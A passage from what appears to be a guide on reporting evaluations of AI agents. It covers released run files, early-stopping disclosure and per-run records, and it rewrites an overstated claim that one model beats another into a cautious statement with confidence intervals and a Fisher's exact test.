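| Cost | Average and range per run, for each model |
| Released files | All artifacts, logs, checks and scores, including those of the failed runs |

If the evaluator stopped early, readers also need the order of the results, the stopping rule and the first point at which it could apply, so that they can repeat the calculation. A separate record for each run lets readers see later changes. *ARE-bench* (2026), a benchmark of research agents, publishes one record per task and attempt and keeps a versioned list of tasks and runs, so readers can see if the number of runs behind a percentage changes.

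Suppose the bookkeeper's first draft reads:

> Model A is the more reliable software developer, with a success rate of 100 percent against 60 percent for model B.

This presents five runs as a long-run success rate and one task as software development in general. It also treats A as the better model, although two equal models would often produce the same gap. A version that the data support is:

> We asked each model to build the same spending tool five times between December 1 and 3, 2026. Model A's tool passed every required check in 5 of 5 runs (95 percent interval 57–100 percent) and model B's in 3 of 5 (23–88 percent). The difference could easily be chance (Fisher's exact test, p = 0.44). We will use A for this tool because the two cost about the same and A did better in these runs. We did not test other tasks.
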